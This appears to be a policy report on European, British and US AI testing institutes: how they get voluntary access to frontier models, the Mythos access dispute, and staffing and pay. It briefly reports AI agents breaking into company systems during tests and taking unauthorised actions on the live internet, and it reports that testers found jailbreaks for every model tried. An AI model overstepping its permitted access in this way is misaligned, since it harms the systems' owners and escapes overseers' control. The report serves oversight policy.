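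Germany's National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an institute. On 31 August, the German news service dpa-AFX reported that the institute, AISI Deutschland, had started work in Berlin. Two existing authorities form its core. The BSI, the federal cybersecurity office, covers "security", meaning attacks on AI systems and their misuse. The BNetzA, the federal regulator for networks such as electricity and telecoms, covers "safety", meaning unintended failures, such as a driverless car noticing an obstacle too late.

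Frontier models don't fit this division well. When an AI agent breaks into a real company's computers during a test, as agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have done, it is both malfunctioning and carrying out a cyberattack. Either authority could claim the case or leave it to the other.

*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes the present arrangement as a "virtual" institution that draws on the two authorities' existing staff and facilities. The government has said that the institute will have no regulatory tasks. It is supposed to advise ministers, assess the opportunities and risks of advanced models, and pass security findings on to businesses and civil society. In July the government could not yet tell parliament what long-term legal form the institute would take, a choice that will also affect what it can pay.

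The ministries plan to broaden the institute's work in a second phase, but Germans disagree about how far to go. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants it to concentrate on threats from frontier models to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence also want it to cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in areas such as employment and healthcare, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026). This broader work would require different expertise, since an expert on pathogens is little help in deciding whether recruitment software treats applicants fairly.

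Pralle and colleagues would extend the institute's remit to specialised models outside the AI Act's systemic-risk category. Their example is a genome-trained model that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. They also give a good reason for having a national institute alongside the AI Office. The Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market, but a government may need to know about a danger that mainly affects its own country.

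France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) brings together four existing organisations without a separate legal entity, as Wählisch notes. They are ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, a computer science research institute; LNE, which tests and certifies products; and PEReN, a government team that gives regulators technical help. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers the network together with the economy ministry.

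A network of existing bodies, such as INESIA, can start quickly because each member already has staff and a legal basis. But a network without legal personality can't sign an agreement with a developer itself. A member or a ministry would have to sign, and the developer would want to know which other members will see its information. The developer has some reason to be cautious, because supporting the implementation of AI regulation was one of INESIA's tasks from the start.

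The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By late November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name AP used in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The centre is still part of NIST, the federal standards agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main contact in the US government for testing and joint research, which was also CAISI's role.

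In 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce also gave the centre the task of representing American interests abroad and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". If that task still applies, the centre would be an awkward partner for the AI Office, because sharing a worrying finding about an American model could help a foreign regulator restrict an American product.

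The centre has no power to compel developers, but it works for the government that imposed the June export controls on Anthropic's models. Neither the British nor the German institute has this kind of leverage over an American company.

### How voluntary access works

A national institute usually gets access to a model through an agreement with its developer. In August 2024 the US institute signed its first such agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, lists making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators among the tasks of the institute's successor, CAISI. The centre signed agreements with three more developers in May 2026, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

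After a developer agrees to give an institute access to a model, the two still have to decide which version the testers get, for how long, whether they can switch off its safeguards, who may see the results, and whose computers the model runs on. If it stays on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to see what the testers ask. Running it on the institute's computers means the developer has to trust the institute to keep the model's weights secret.

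The side receiving access can have the same concern. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* cites a Financial Times report that one issue in negotiations by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, over an Anthropic model was how much access the company itself would have to EU systems. An agency that uses an American model to look for flaws in European software could show an American company where that software is weak.

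The British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and models in Anthropic's Mythos series before release, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that it also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public release in September 2026. These models were among the most capable in the world at the time, and no law required either company to provide them.

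#### What the institutes publish

The British institute publishes results on individual models and general findings from many tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) presents general findings from two years of testing. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the testers found a way round the safeguards of every system they tried. The time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

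The institute's report deliberately makes no policy recommendations. The institute publishes measurements and leaves the judging to ministers. It also has reason to leave out some measurements, because a detailed description of a working jailbreak would help people misuse the model.

Companies can benefit from this reticence. Wählisch points out that a developer can mention government testing in its own report on a model without disclosing what the testers found, how the developer responded, or whether the institute thought the response was enough. Readers may then assume the institute approved the model, although the institute has said the science is not yet mature enough for outsiders to certify a system as safe.

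#### When a developer declines

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only, and the UK institute did not get access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. According to the Financial Times, which the article cites, Anthropic did give access to similar American organisations. The company had not explained its decision.

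The British government had no legal way to respond. Its spokesperson said that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute wouldn't get to test new models from either company. If those reports were right, the institute was losing its two most important sources of frontier models within weeks.

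A developer that refuses testing loses the institute's free expert evaluation and the right to mention it, and annoys a government that may one day write a law. But cooperating takes up staff time and may delay a release while a competitor goes ahead untested. This may explain why, according to Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*, OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Trump administration for "an equal playing field" in which its planned voluntary framework would cover all highly capable models.

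At the end of 2026, Britain still relied on AI companies to cooperate voluntarily. On 1 December, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* said that Burnham had asked the companies to be transparent and was offering them the institute's expertise for independent evaluation. He also wants a G20 agreement that would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. The agreement might eventually turn requests into duties, but he does not plan to conclude it until the end of 2027.

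In July 2026, models being tested at the UK institute took unauthorised actions on the live internet. This raises the question of who supervises a public tester. Wählisch wants Germany to have an independent process for reviewing serious incidents.

### The Mythos case

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company offered the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The UK institute tested the model and published an evaluation within a week, but no EU institution had access.

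This worried European governments and banks because, until they had access to the model, they depended on others to tell them which of their systems were vulnerable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*, the model found more than 10,000 serious and previously unknown flaws in its first month in the programme, including some in software that European banks and public authorities use. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank asked for access.

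The European Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing in early May. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the company declined because of the short notice. Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, told the committee on 6 May that her staff had talked to Anthropic but did not have the model. She said their analysis showed the model had significant capabilities, so they must have relied on what Anthropic and others had disclosed.

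The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic. When a journalist asked Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson, whether the Commission had requested access, he avoided the question. So it isn't certain that Anthropic ever refused a clear request. The company may have been stalling, or the Commission may have spent several meetings working out what it wanted.

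Around 11 May, OpenAI offered the Commission its own cyber model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, in a letter from George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the company's side of the talks. Regnier welcomed the offer but couldn't say who would receive the model. He said it might be ENISA, the AI Office or DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy. The EU therefore had no settled recipient for a model even when a developer was willing to share one, while in Britain the recipient was well known.

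Commission officials flew to San Francisco and met Anthropic on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

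ENISA then spent more than three months without the model. According to a source cited in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, the EU first had to agree terms with the company and build a framework for secure access. Before they had finished, the United States imposed export controls in June on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* notes that even after the controls ended, Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. Anthropic may not have been free to give ENISA the access it had offered for part of the summer.

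The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1, which ENISA would not get. OpenAI was much quicker, and ENISA received its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, about a week after launch, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*.

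#### What the case can and cannot show

The case shows that voluntary access can take a week or five months, depending on the developer and its government. For a cyber model this is a serious weakness, because the agency needs to find the flaws before attackers do. The EU also wasn't ready to receive the model, and some of the summer's delay came from secure-access arrangements it could have prepared in advance. Techzine reports that the Commission and ENISA are now working on a plan for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

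Anthropic may have trusted the British institute partly because it couldn't punish the company, but the case doesn't prove this. ENISA doesn't supervise model developers either, and it waited five months. The British institute had an experienced team and an existing relationship with Anthropic, and Britain is a close intelligence partner of the United States. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* noted at the time that the White House was worried about wider sharing of Mythos. Any of these factors could explain the difference without the AI Act having played a part.

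The case is even weaker evidence about compelled access, because the Commission couldn't use Article 92 until August. The Next Web was wrong to write in June that the AI Act had no mechanism to make an American company share its model with European regulators, since Article 92 was about to come into force. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said in a parliamentary answer that access would be mandatory "where necessary" from August, as quoted by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

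Anthropic handed over the model five weeks after those powers took effect, so they may have influenced its decision. But the company had made its offer two months before they took effect, and the end of the American restrictions could also explain the timing. According to Clubic, the Commission didn't say whether political pressure had made the difference.

Techzine reports that ENISA may use Mythos only for defensive purposes, which means finding and repairing flaws in software. An Article 92 evaluation would examine Mythos itself, as the British institute did. Clubic is therefore wrong to present ENISA's access as one of the first uses of the AI Act's power to examine models directly. At the end of the summer, the EU had a powerful security tool, but no one had announced any access that would let the AI Office supervise the company that made it.

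### Should testers and regulators be separate?

Before release, a developer decides what an outside tester sees. If its engineers suspect that a safeguard is weak, they have more reason to show a scientific partner, who may help them repair it, than a regulator that can fine the company. On this view, an institute learns more if it has no enforcement powers. Pralle and colleagues think the British institute has benefited from a scientific mandate clearly distinct from regulation, and Bitkom wants Germany to copy the British model "as closely as possible".

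Bitkom represents digital companies, which naturally prefer a tester that can't give them orders. The argument could still be right, because whether developers withhold information from regulators doesn't depend on who points it out.

#### The German worry

Germany has made the problem hard for itself by building its institute around two authorities with enforcement powers. The BNetzA has a central role in enforcing the AI Act in Germany, and the BSI can enforce rules on information security. Pralle and colleagues describe how this might worry a developer:

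1. It voluntarily tells the institute about a weakness in its model.
2. The information reaches the BNetzA, which is part of the institute's core.
3. The BNetzA asks the Commission to use its powers over the developer, which the Act allows where this is necessary and proportionate to help a national authority do its own supervisory work.

The risk to the developer is limited. The BNetzA can't fine a company for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. It would need its own case that depends on the model, such as an investigation of a product built on it, and the Commission could still decline to act. Developers of systemic-risk models also have reporting duties to the AI Office, so an honest company would often have informed the office already.

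Developers might still be cautious about sharing models voluntarily, because their lawyers will consider the worst case. A company that shares a model with a scientific partner today also can't be sure that the German government won't give the institute regulatory tasks later, when it already has the company's information.

Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute pass only general findings that don't concern a particular developer to the BSI and BNetzA. An independent institute could do this easily, but the suggestion is an odd fit for the present one, which consists of those two authorities. Until the institute has its own staff, Germany could name the officials who may see a developer's information and bar them from enforcement work. The UK institute already restricts information to named groups within its own organisation, but a developer would have to trust the officials not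 to share its information with colleagues in the same building.

Strictly barring the institute from sharing findings about individual models with the regulator would protect developers' trust, but it would also withhold the findings on which the regulator could most easily act. If the institute found that one particular model helps people attack power stations, the regulator would need to know which model, and a general warning about frontier models would be of little use.

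#### The objection from dependence

Wählisch warns that an institute that relies on a company's goodwill for access to its models may hesitate to criticise the company too strongly. If the institute finds a serious flaw, it can only recommend a repair, and the developer can release the model without one. He wants Germany to decide in advance which authority can demand corrective action and when the BSI, the BNetzA or the AI Office must become involved.

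This objection and the argument for separation both rest on the fact that the developer can stop cooperating. Supporters of separation want to avoid giving the developer a reason to stop, while critics worry about what an institute might do or leave undone to keep the developer cooperating.

#### What the institutes obtained

The British record up to August 2026 supports separating testing from enforcement. A British institute without enforcement powers repeatedly tested leading models before release, while the European Commission, which was about to become the regulator, held a series of meetings about Mythos.

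The events of September fit the argument much less well. The British institute was no closer to becoming a regulator, yet Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it. According to IT Pro, British officials suspected a wider protectionist shift among American companies. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to ENISA within about a week, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine the company. ENISA is an EU agency that works closely with the Commission, though it isn't the regulator itself, and that connection didn't deter OpenAI.

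The American centre is harder still to explain if developers mainly fear testers with ties to those in power, because it works for the government that had imposed the June controls. Developers with that fear would avoid the centre, but Anthropic reportedly gave Mythos 5.1 to American organisations and not to British ones.

These are only a few cases, and the companies haven't explained their motives. Still, they suggest that a developer's relations with its own government matter at least as much as the tester's mandate. Separating testing from enforcement may make a developer more willing to share details once it has decided to cooperate, as supporters of separation mostly claim, but it doesn't make the developer cooperate in the first place.

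#### What the institute published

On the whole, the British institute's publications don't suggest that dependence has made it timid. The institute has said that it could get round the safeguards of every system it tested. It also published a post about what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" with Mythos 5, which was not good publicity for Anthropic.

At the end of November the institute went further in a letter to the prime minister, which his office published. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's conclusion that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute also believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control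 them. The letter suggests that the institute was not softening its warnings to please developers.

However, most of this criticism is about the industry as a whole. It is safer for an institute to say that all safeguards can fail than to say that one company should delay its next model. The post on Mythos 5 did name a company, Anthropic, which left the institute out of the tests of the next version. There is no evidence that this was a punishment, and later reports that OpenAI might also withhold models point to a broader cause. Still, an institute that wanted to keep its access might see this as a reason to avoid criticizing companies by name.

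The softening that Wählisch fears would also be hard to detect, because it would consist of a sentence cut from a draft or a recommendation made by phone and never written down. Someone would have to compare what the testers told the company with what the institute published, and the public has access only to what was published.

There is somewhat better evidence that developers respond to findings without being forced to. The British government says the institute works with companies to strengthen their safeguards, and universal jailbreaks became much harder to find. But this is the government's account of its own institute. Companies also have commercial reasons to improve their safeguards, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the institute's advice.

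## Staff, pay and budgets

Access to a model is of little use without people who can test it, so the number of models a public body can examine depends heavily on how it hires. Few people can do this testing, and the best of them earn far more in industry than any government pays.

### How many people the AI Office has

The AI Office has about 140 staff, or 71, or 36, depending on who is counting and what they count.

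Henna Virkkunen gave the highest staff figure. Pisonero Hernández reported that she told the European Parliament in early summer 2026 that the Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. But this figure covers the entire Office, much of which does little or no enforcement. At its launch, the Office had separate units for AI and robotics, AI's benefits to society, and innovation policy, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024).

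Two units do most of the supervision of model developers. Unit A.2 handles regulation and compliance. Unit A.3, the safety unit, examines how developers of the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put their combined staff at 71 just before the enforcement powers began. In the same week, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, fewer than the "over 40" Virkkunen gave. Some people may have left, or Stan may have excluded support staff.

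The Office has grown quickly from a low base. In December 2024 the German MEP Axel Voss complained in *Getting serious about AI rules* that it had around 85 staff, only about 30 of them working on the AI Act. By autumn 2025 it had more than 125 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which would have brought the total to at least 160. If Virkkunen's "more than 140" was close to the true total, either recruitment fell short or people left. But the share of staff who work on the Act has probably risen, from about a third in Voss's count to about half if the 71 are a fair measure.

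Reports of planned posts are just as hard to reconcile. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported in November that the Office wanted 53 more people to handle the AI systems that the 2026 amendments would move to Brussels, and to run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a July call for applicants, offers only about 40 posts, spread over 2027. At the end of July, AP reported 38 additional people and implied that they were about to start work. These may have been the same posts as the Commission's 40, in which case the Commission hadn't yet hired the people AP described.

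The 40 posts are not certain either. They depend on the EU's budget for 2027 and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop recruitment. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027.

### Budgets and computing

The UK's AI Security Institute is larger than the whole AI Office, and it has no law to enforce.

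| Body | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Over 140, including 71 in the compliance and safety units (mid-2026) | EUR 46.5 million (period unclear) |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | About 250, including about 90 technical staff (August 2025) | GBP 66 million a year |
| AISI Deutschland | Existing staff of two federal authorities | EUR 60 million to at least EUR 75 million a year (proposals) |

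The British staff numbers come from Transformer, and the British and German budget figures come from Pralle and colleagues. At the exchange rates Transformer used in 2025, GBP 66 million is about EUR 75 million, so the larger German proposal would roughly match the British budget. At the British ratio of budget to staff, EUR 60 million to EUR 75 million would support about 200 to 250 people. This estimate is rough because Germany may want to spend more on computing or hire fewer, better-paid people.

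The AI Office's EUR 46.5 million is harder to interpret. Transformer took the figure from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, and compared it with the GBP 100 million with which the British institute began, but didn't say how many years either sum covered. The Office may also have to spend some of the money on work unrelated to frontier models.

The difference in technical staff probably matters more than either budget. Britain's AI Security Institute had about 90 technical staff in 2025, while the AI Office's entire safety unit had around 40 a year later. In a job advertisement titled *Expression of Interest*, the institute calls itself the world's largest and best-funded team dedicated to understanding the risks of advanced AI. It can also leave its technical staff to their research. The AI Office's specialists have to read developers' reports, help investigate suspected infringements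 and deal with other governments, which takes time from testing.

Computing is the least documented of these resources. Pralle and colleagues say the British institute has priority access to it, but don't say how much. A tester needs less computing of its own when the model runs on the developer's servers, but normally has to supply the computers for a model whose weights anyone can download. Thorough elicitation could make that expensive for the AI Office.

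### How the Commission hires a specialist

Suppose that a researcher who has tested language models at a university wants to join the AI Office in 2027. The Commission's July call describes the route:

1. She must be an EU citizen, know one official EU language thoroughly and have a satisfactory knowledge of a second.
2. She registers as a candidate for contract work in the database of EPSO, the EU's central recruitment office.
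3. By midday on 8 September 2026 she also fills in a separate form for the AI Office, choosing one of four profiles: technology specialist, legal officer, operations specialist or paralegal.
4. The Commission stores her form. Each time a post becomes vacant, it searches the stored forms for the best matches.
5. If she is among them, the Commission may ask her to take computer-based multiple-choice tests, to come to an interview, or both.
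6. If she passes, the Commission can offer her a contract but doesn't have to.

Contract staff at the AI Office start with a one-year contract. Extensions can bring the total to six years, after which they have to leave or find a different kind of post. The EU sorts contract staff into four function groups. Technology specialists, legal officers and operations specialists belong to the highest, Function Group IV, and paralegals belong to Function Group III.

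This is a normal way to fill a contract post in Brussels, but it works badly in this labour market. A candidate who filled in the form in August 2026 could wait more than a year for a suitable vacancy, without knowing whether one will open. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, told Transformer in 2025 that hiring took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited.

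The Commission also hasn't said how it will divide the 40 posts among the four profiles. If it divided them equally, the Office would gain ten technology specialists. Some of them might not be testers, since that profile includes people who study AI chips, forecast trends or audit companies.

#### Pay and nationality

The call gives no salaries. Commission job postings that Transformer examined in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000, and EU staff pay very little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector but don't compete with what AI experts earn. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn $1 million or more, over eight times the top of the Commission's range.

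No public body will close a gap of that size. Universities, non-profit evaluators and national institutes are a more useful comparison, because they are the realistic alternatives for someone who has already decided not to work for an AI company. A few thousand euros more, a longer contract or a faster hiring decision could change which of these employers that person chooses.

The citizenship rule shrinks the pool of candidates further. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that few AI specialists have European nationality, and that those in demand often go to the United States or to hubs such as London, Paris and Amsterdam instead of Brussels. There is also pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any fixed rule required this and thought it was an unspoken political wish. An unspoken wish could be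 harder for a manager to deal with than a rule, because there is no formal way to request an exemption.

Despite low pay and slow procedures, the Office has attracted some strong people. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. Jan Brauner came to the safety unit from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. We can't tell from these hires how many others gave up.

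#### Two posts that stayed empty

When the AI Office opened at the end of May 2024, it had no head of AI safety and no lead scientific adviser. According to Agence Europe, the Commission expected to name them that summer at the earliest.

The EU AI Office took almost 19 months to find a head for its safety unit. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the job had gone to Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy. By then the code of practice was finished, and developers' duties had applied for more than four months.

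The Commission took even longer to appoint a lead scientific adviser. Applications closed in December 2024, and a year later the post was still empty. By the end of July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, according to Politis. The vacancy lasted between 18 and 26 months. Both posts were filled when the enforcement powers began.

A vacancy at this level can make it harder to fill other posts. Petropoulos and Reddel argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the adviser would strongly influence hiring, and that good scientists would be reluctant to join an office without a well-qualified scientist at the top. They wanted the Commission to invite leading researchers to apply instead of choosing an insider. Abate's appointment fits that advice, though the Office hired its first technical staff without him.

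### Paying above civil service rates

The British institute is part of a government department but pays its specialists more than ordinary civil servants. Its job advertisements have offered technical staff a normal civil service salary plus a technical allowance, which lets the institute pay a machine learning engineer more without raising the pay of every official of the same rank.

Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, told Transformer that it was meant to work like a start-up within government, free of much of the usual bureaucracy. The institute can also hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. Its hires include Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI. The institute cannot match those companies' salaries either, so the allowance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The work itself, early access to models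 and its London location probably help.

Germany has a harder problem with pay. Pralle and colleagues doubt that ordinary public-sector salaries will attract frontier AI experts. They cite the payroll company Rise, which reports that pay for AI safety specialists has risen 45% since 2023. They suggest turning AISI Deutschland into a limited liability company (GmbH) owned solely by the federal government.

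The proposed model is SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for disruptive innovation, which funds risky inventions. SPRIND is a GmbH (limited company) with its own law, the SPRIND Act of 2023. The government would control a GmbH for AI testing in much the same way. As sole shareholder, it would appoint the director, could give instructions and would have full rights to information.

#### What the company form does and what needs a law

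A GmbH is a company under private law, so public-sector collective pay agreements don't bind it as they bind a federal authority. But German law also has a *Besserstellungsverbot*, a ban on preferential treatment, which stops bodies that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. An institute founded as a GmbH could therefore negotiate its own salaries, but without further government action it would still have to set them at about the federal level.

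SPRIND can avoid the ban because its Act lets it decide for itself to pay more when compelling reasons require it. The legislature reasoned that an employer in a competitive field has to negotiate quickly and make binding offers. Bitkom wants a similar arrangement for the AI institute.

A second freedom is to carry money into later years and move it between approved purposes. German authorities normally receive money for one year at a time, while the risks that an AI institute has to study can change within weeks. The Federal Budget Code allows the state to grant this freedom by designating money for "self-administration", and the SPRIND Act does so for 30% of SPRIND's annual federal funding. With a budget of EUR 60 million, the same share would be EUR 18 million, which the institute could, for example, save for an expensive set of tests in the following year.

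Pralle and colleagues acknowledge that both of these freedoms depend on legislation, and they leave open whether Germany could achieve something similar without a company. Britain's experience suggests that a government department can pay specialists more if the rules allow it, although German budget and pay law is different. If parliament has to pass an exemption in any case, the argument for a GmbH rests less on higher salaries than on flexible management and the possible benefit of distance from the two regulators that now run the institute.

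The Commission can't easily copy this approach, because EU law sets the terms for the AI Office's staff. A pay supplement for AI specialists could require changing rules that cover the staff of every EU institution.

### How many testers would be enough

The calculation below uses round numbers to illustrate how the workload grows. No institute has published these numbers as its plan.

Assume that a full evaluation covers four risk areas, with three specialists in each, and takes six weeks:

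4 × 3 × 6 = 72 person-weeks per model

If developers release 12 models a year that deserve this treatment, the testers need

12 × 72 = 864 person-weeks a year

A full-time tester works about 44 weeks a year after holidays and sick leave, so one body needs

864 ÷ 44 ≈ 20 full-time testers

If three bodies each repeated all the work, Europe would need about 59 testers. The 39 extra testers would roughly equal the staff of the AI Office's safety unit, or all the posts the Commission hopes to fill in 2027. Few people would choose to spend this much on repetition, though some is useful because a second team may catch what the first missed.

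The number of releases is the least certain assumption. If it doubles to 24, one body needs about 39 testers and three bodies need about 118 in total. Tens of models may soon cross the AI Act's computing threshold, so 24 is plausible. But many of those models will be well behind the frontier and won't need six weeks of testing.

The calculation also assumes that specialists are interchangeable and that releases are evenly spaced. Anthropic and OpenAI both released major models in September 2026. Each evaluation occupies 12 people, so a staff of 20 can't fully test two models at the same time. If the cyber experts are busy with one model, a biologist can't run the cyber tests on the other.

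The testers must also design new tests, maintain secure computers, recruit people for human baselines and repeat tests when a developer changes its safeguards. The 864 person-weeks don't include this work. The budget would also have to cover managers, lawyers, turnover, unfilled posts and computing.

Even with these omissions, the sum gives a sense of scale. The AI Office's safety unit could perhaps supply 20 testers if half its people did nothing but test. The other half would have to do everything else, including handling the answers to the information requests it reportedly sent to more than 30 companies in August. The Office has therefore sought outside technical help through a tender, which The EU AI Act Newsletter covered.

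#### Calls for 160 or 200 staff

The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. According to Christoph, it found that the Office's projected staffing and budget looked inadequate for its enforcement work. He gives no calculation for the figure of 160, so it is best read as an informed judgement of roughly how many staff are needed.

The two units' 71 people are less than half of 160, and the 40 new posts would still leave the Office about 49 short. The true gap is probably somewhat bigger, because the compliance unit also works on parts of the AI Act unrelated to general-purpose models.

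Voss wanted at least 200 people in the two units. An MEP's opinion piece in European Business Review made the same demand and pointed out that Virkkunen had promised 200 staff for enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That comparison is an argument for treating the two laws equally, but it doesn't show how many people either needs. It may even understate the need, because supervising a platform rarely requires the expertise to judge whether a chatbot's advice on growing a virus would work.

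The Office's workload has also increased since Voss made his demand, because the 2026 amendments gave it what a Council of the EU document called "a large number of AI systems" to oversee. Christoph warned in May that these extra duties would make the shortage worse. Handling complaints about many chatbots could easily pull staff away from testing the few most dangerous models.

### Do national institutes enlarge the pool or drain it?

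In the short run, national institutes and the AI Office compete for many of the same people. At least two AI Office employees moved to the British institute in 2025, according to Transformer. A European who goes to London can expect better pay and more colleagues who do the same work. The British institute also has a larger pool to hire from, because it can hire nearly anyone the AI Office can, while the AI Office can't hire a British or Indian tester who lacks an EU passport.

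A German institute that paid well might be a more serious rival for staff. EU citizens can move to Germany more easily because it is in the EU, and Pralle and colleagues think recruiting would be easier in Berlin than in the other German cities that wanted the institute. For now, AISI Deutschland draws on staff from the BSI and the BNetzA, which moves existing specialists without adding many new ones and may leave those authorities with fewer people for their own work.

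The counterargument is that national institutes give Europe more specialists, by training new ones and keeping others from leaving. People learn to run frontier evaluations by doing them with access to a model, which few places outside the AI companies offer. Grosse-Holz, for example, took what she had learned at the British institute to Brussels. An institute in Berlin or Paris could also keep people who would never move to Brussels but might otherwise go to California.

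Two or three moves in each direction are too few to support a conclusion. Competition for specialists seems likely to dominate for the next few years, because training them takes longer than poaching them. Whether Europe as a whole gains after that depends on whether the AI Office can use specialists who work elsewhere.

#### Secondments

One way to share specialists is secondment. Under the Commission's general scheme for seconded national experts, a national administration keeps paying an employee who works for the Commission, usually for a few years. A German tester could work at the AI Office on German pay, and the Office wouldn't need an exception from its own salary scale. The European Central Bank already supervises large banks with teams that combine its own staff and national staff.

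This would also avoid the question of whether a national institute counts as an "independent expert" under Article 92, since the tester would work as a member of the Office. The scheme is less suited to Britain, which has the most experienced testers but is outside the EU.

Developers might be less enthusiastic. A secondee who helps the Commission evaluate a model later returns to a national government, perhaps to an institute that asks the same company for voluntary access. The company may worry that she will take its secrets with her. If she had learned about its models in an earlier voluntary test, the company would also worry about that information reaching a regulator, a concern that AISI Deutschland's ties to regulators already raise. Both sides would need written rules about what information she may use and what she must leave behind.

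A national institute must also be willing to lose one of its best testers for several years. The AI Office could offer something in return, such as experience with compelled access, which no national institute can provide.

#### Conflicts of interest

Many of the best-qualified candidates have worked for an AI company, and some may still hold its shares. The only sentence on this in the Commission's call states that the post will be subject to rules on conflicts of interest. The EU's general staff rules, which contain the details, bar officials from handling matters in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence. For two years after someone leaves, the institution can also forbid or restrict a new job that is related to their recent work and could conflict with the institution's interests. Broadly similar rules apply to contract staff.

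The rules on staff leaving may be the more difficult ones for the AI Office. A technology specialist's contract lasts at most six years and may initially be for only one, so she has to think about her next employer from the start. The companies whose models she tests are the obvious candidates, and she may go easier on one she hopes to join, even without meaning to.

Strict limits on a researcher's next job would reduce that danger but make the present job less attractive. Someone who has turned down a seven-figure salary for a one-year contract might reasonably refuse to stay out of the industry for another two years. Longer contracts would help with both problems, since a specialist with a secure post has less reason to please a future employer. The Commission could also keep former employees of a company away from that company's models for a time, but in a unit of about 40 people, this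 may exclude the only expert on a particular risk.

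## Who runs which tests

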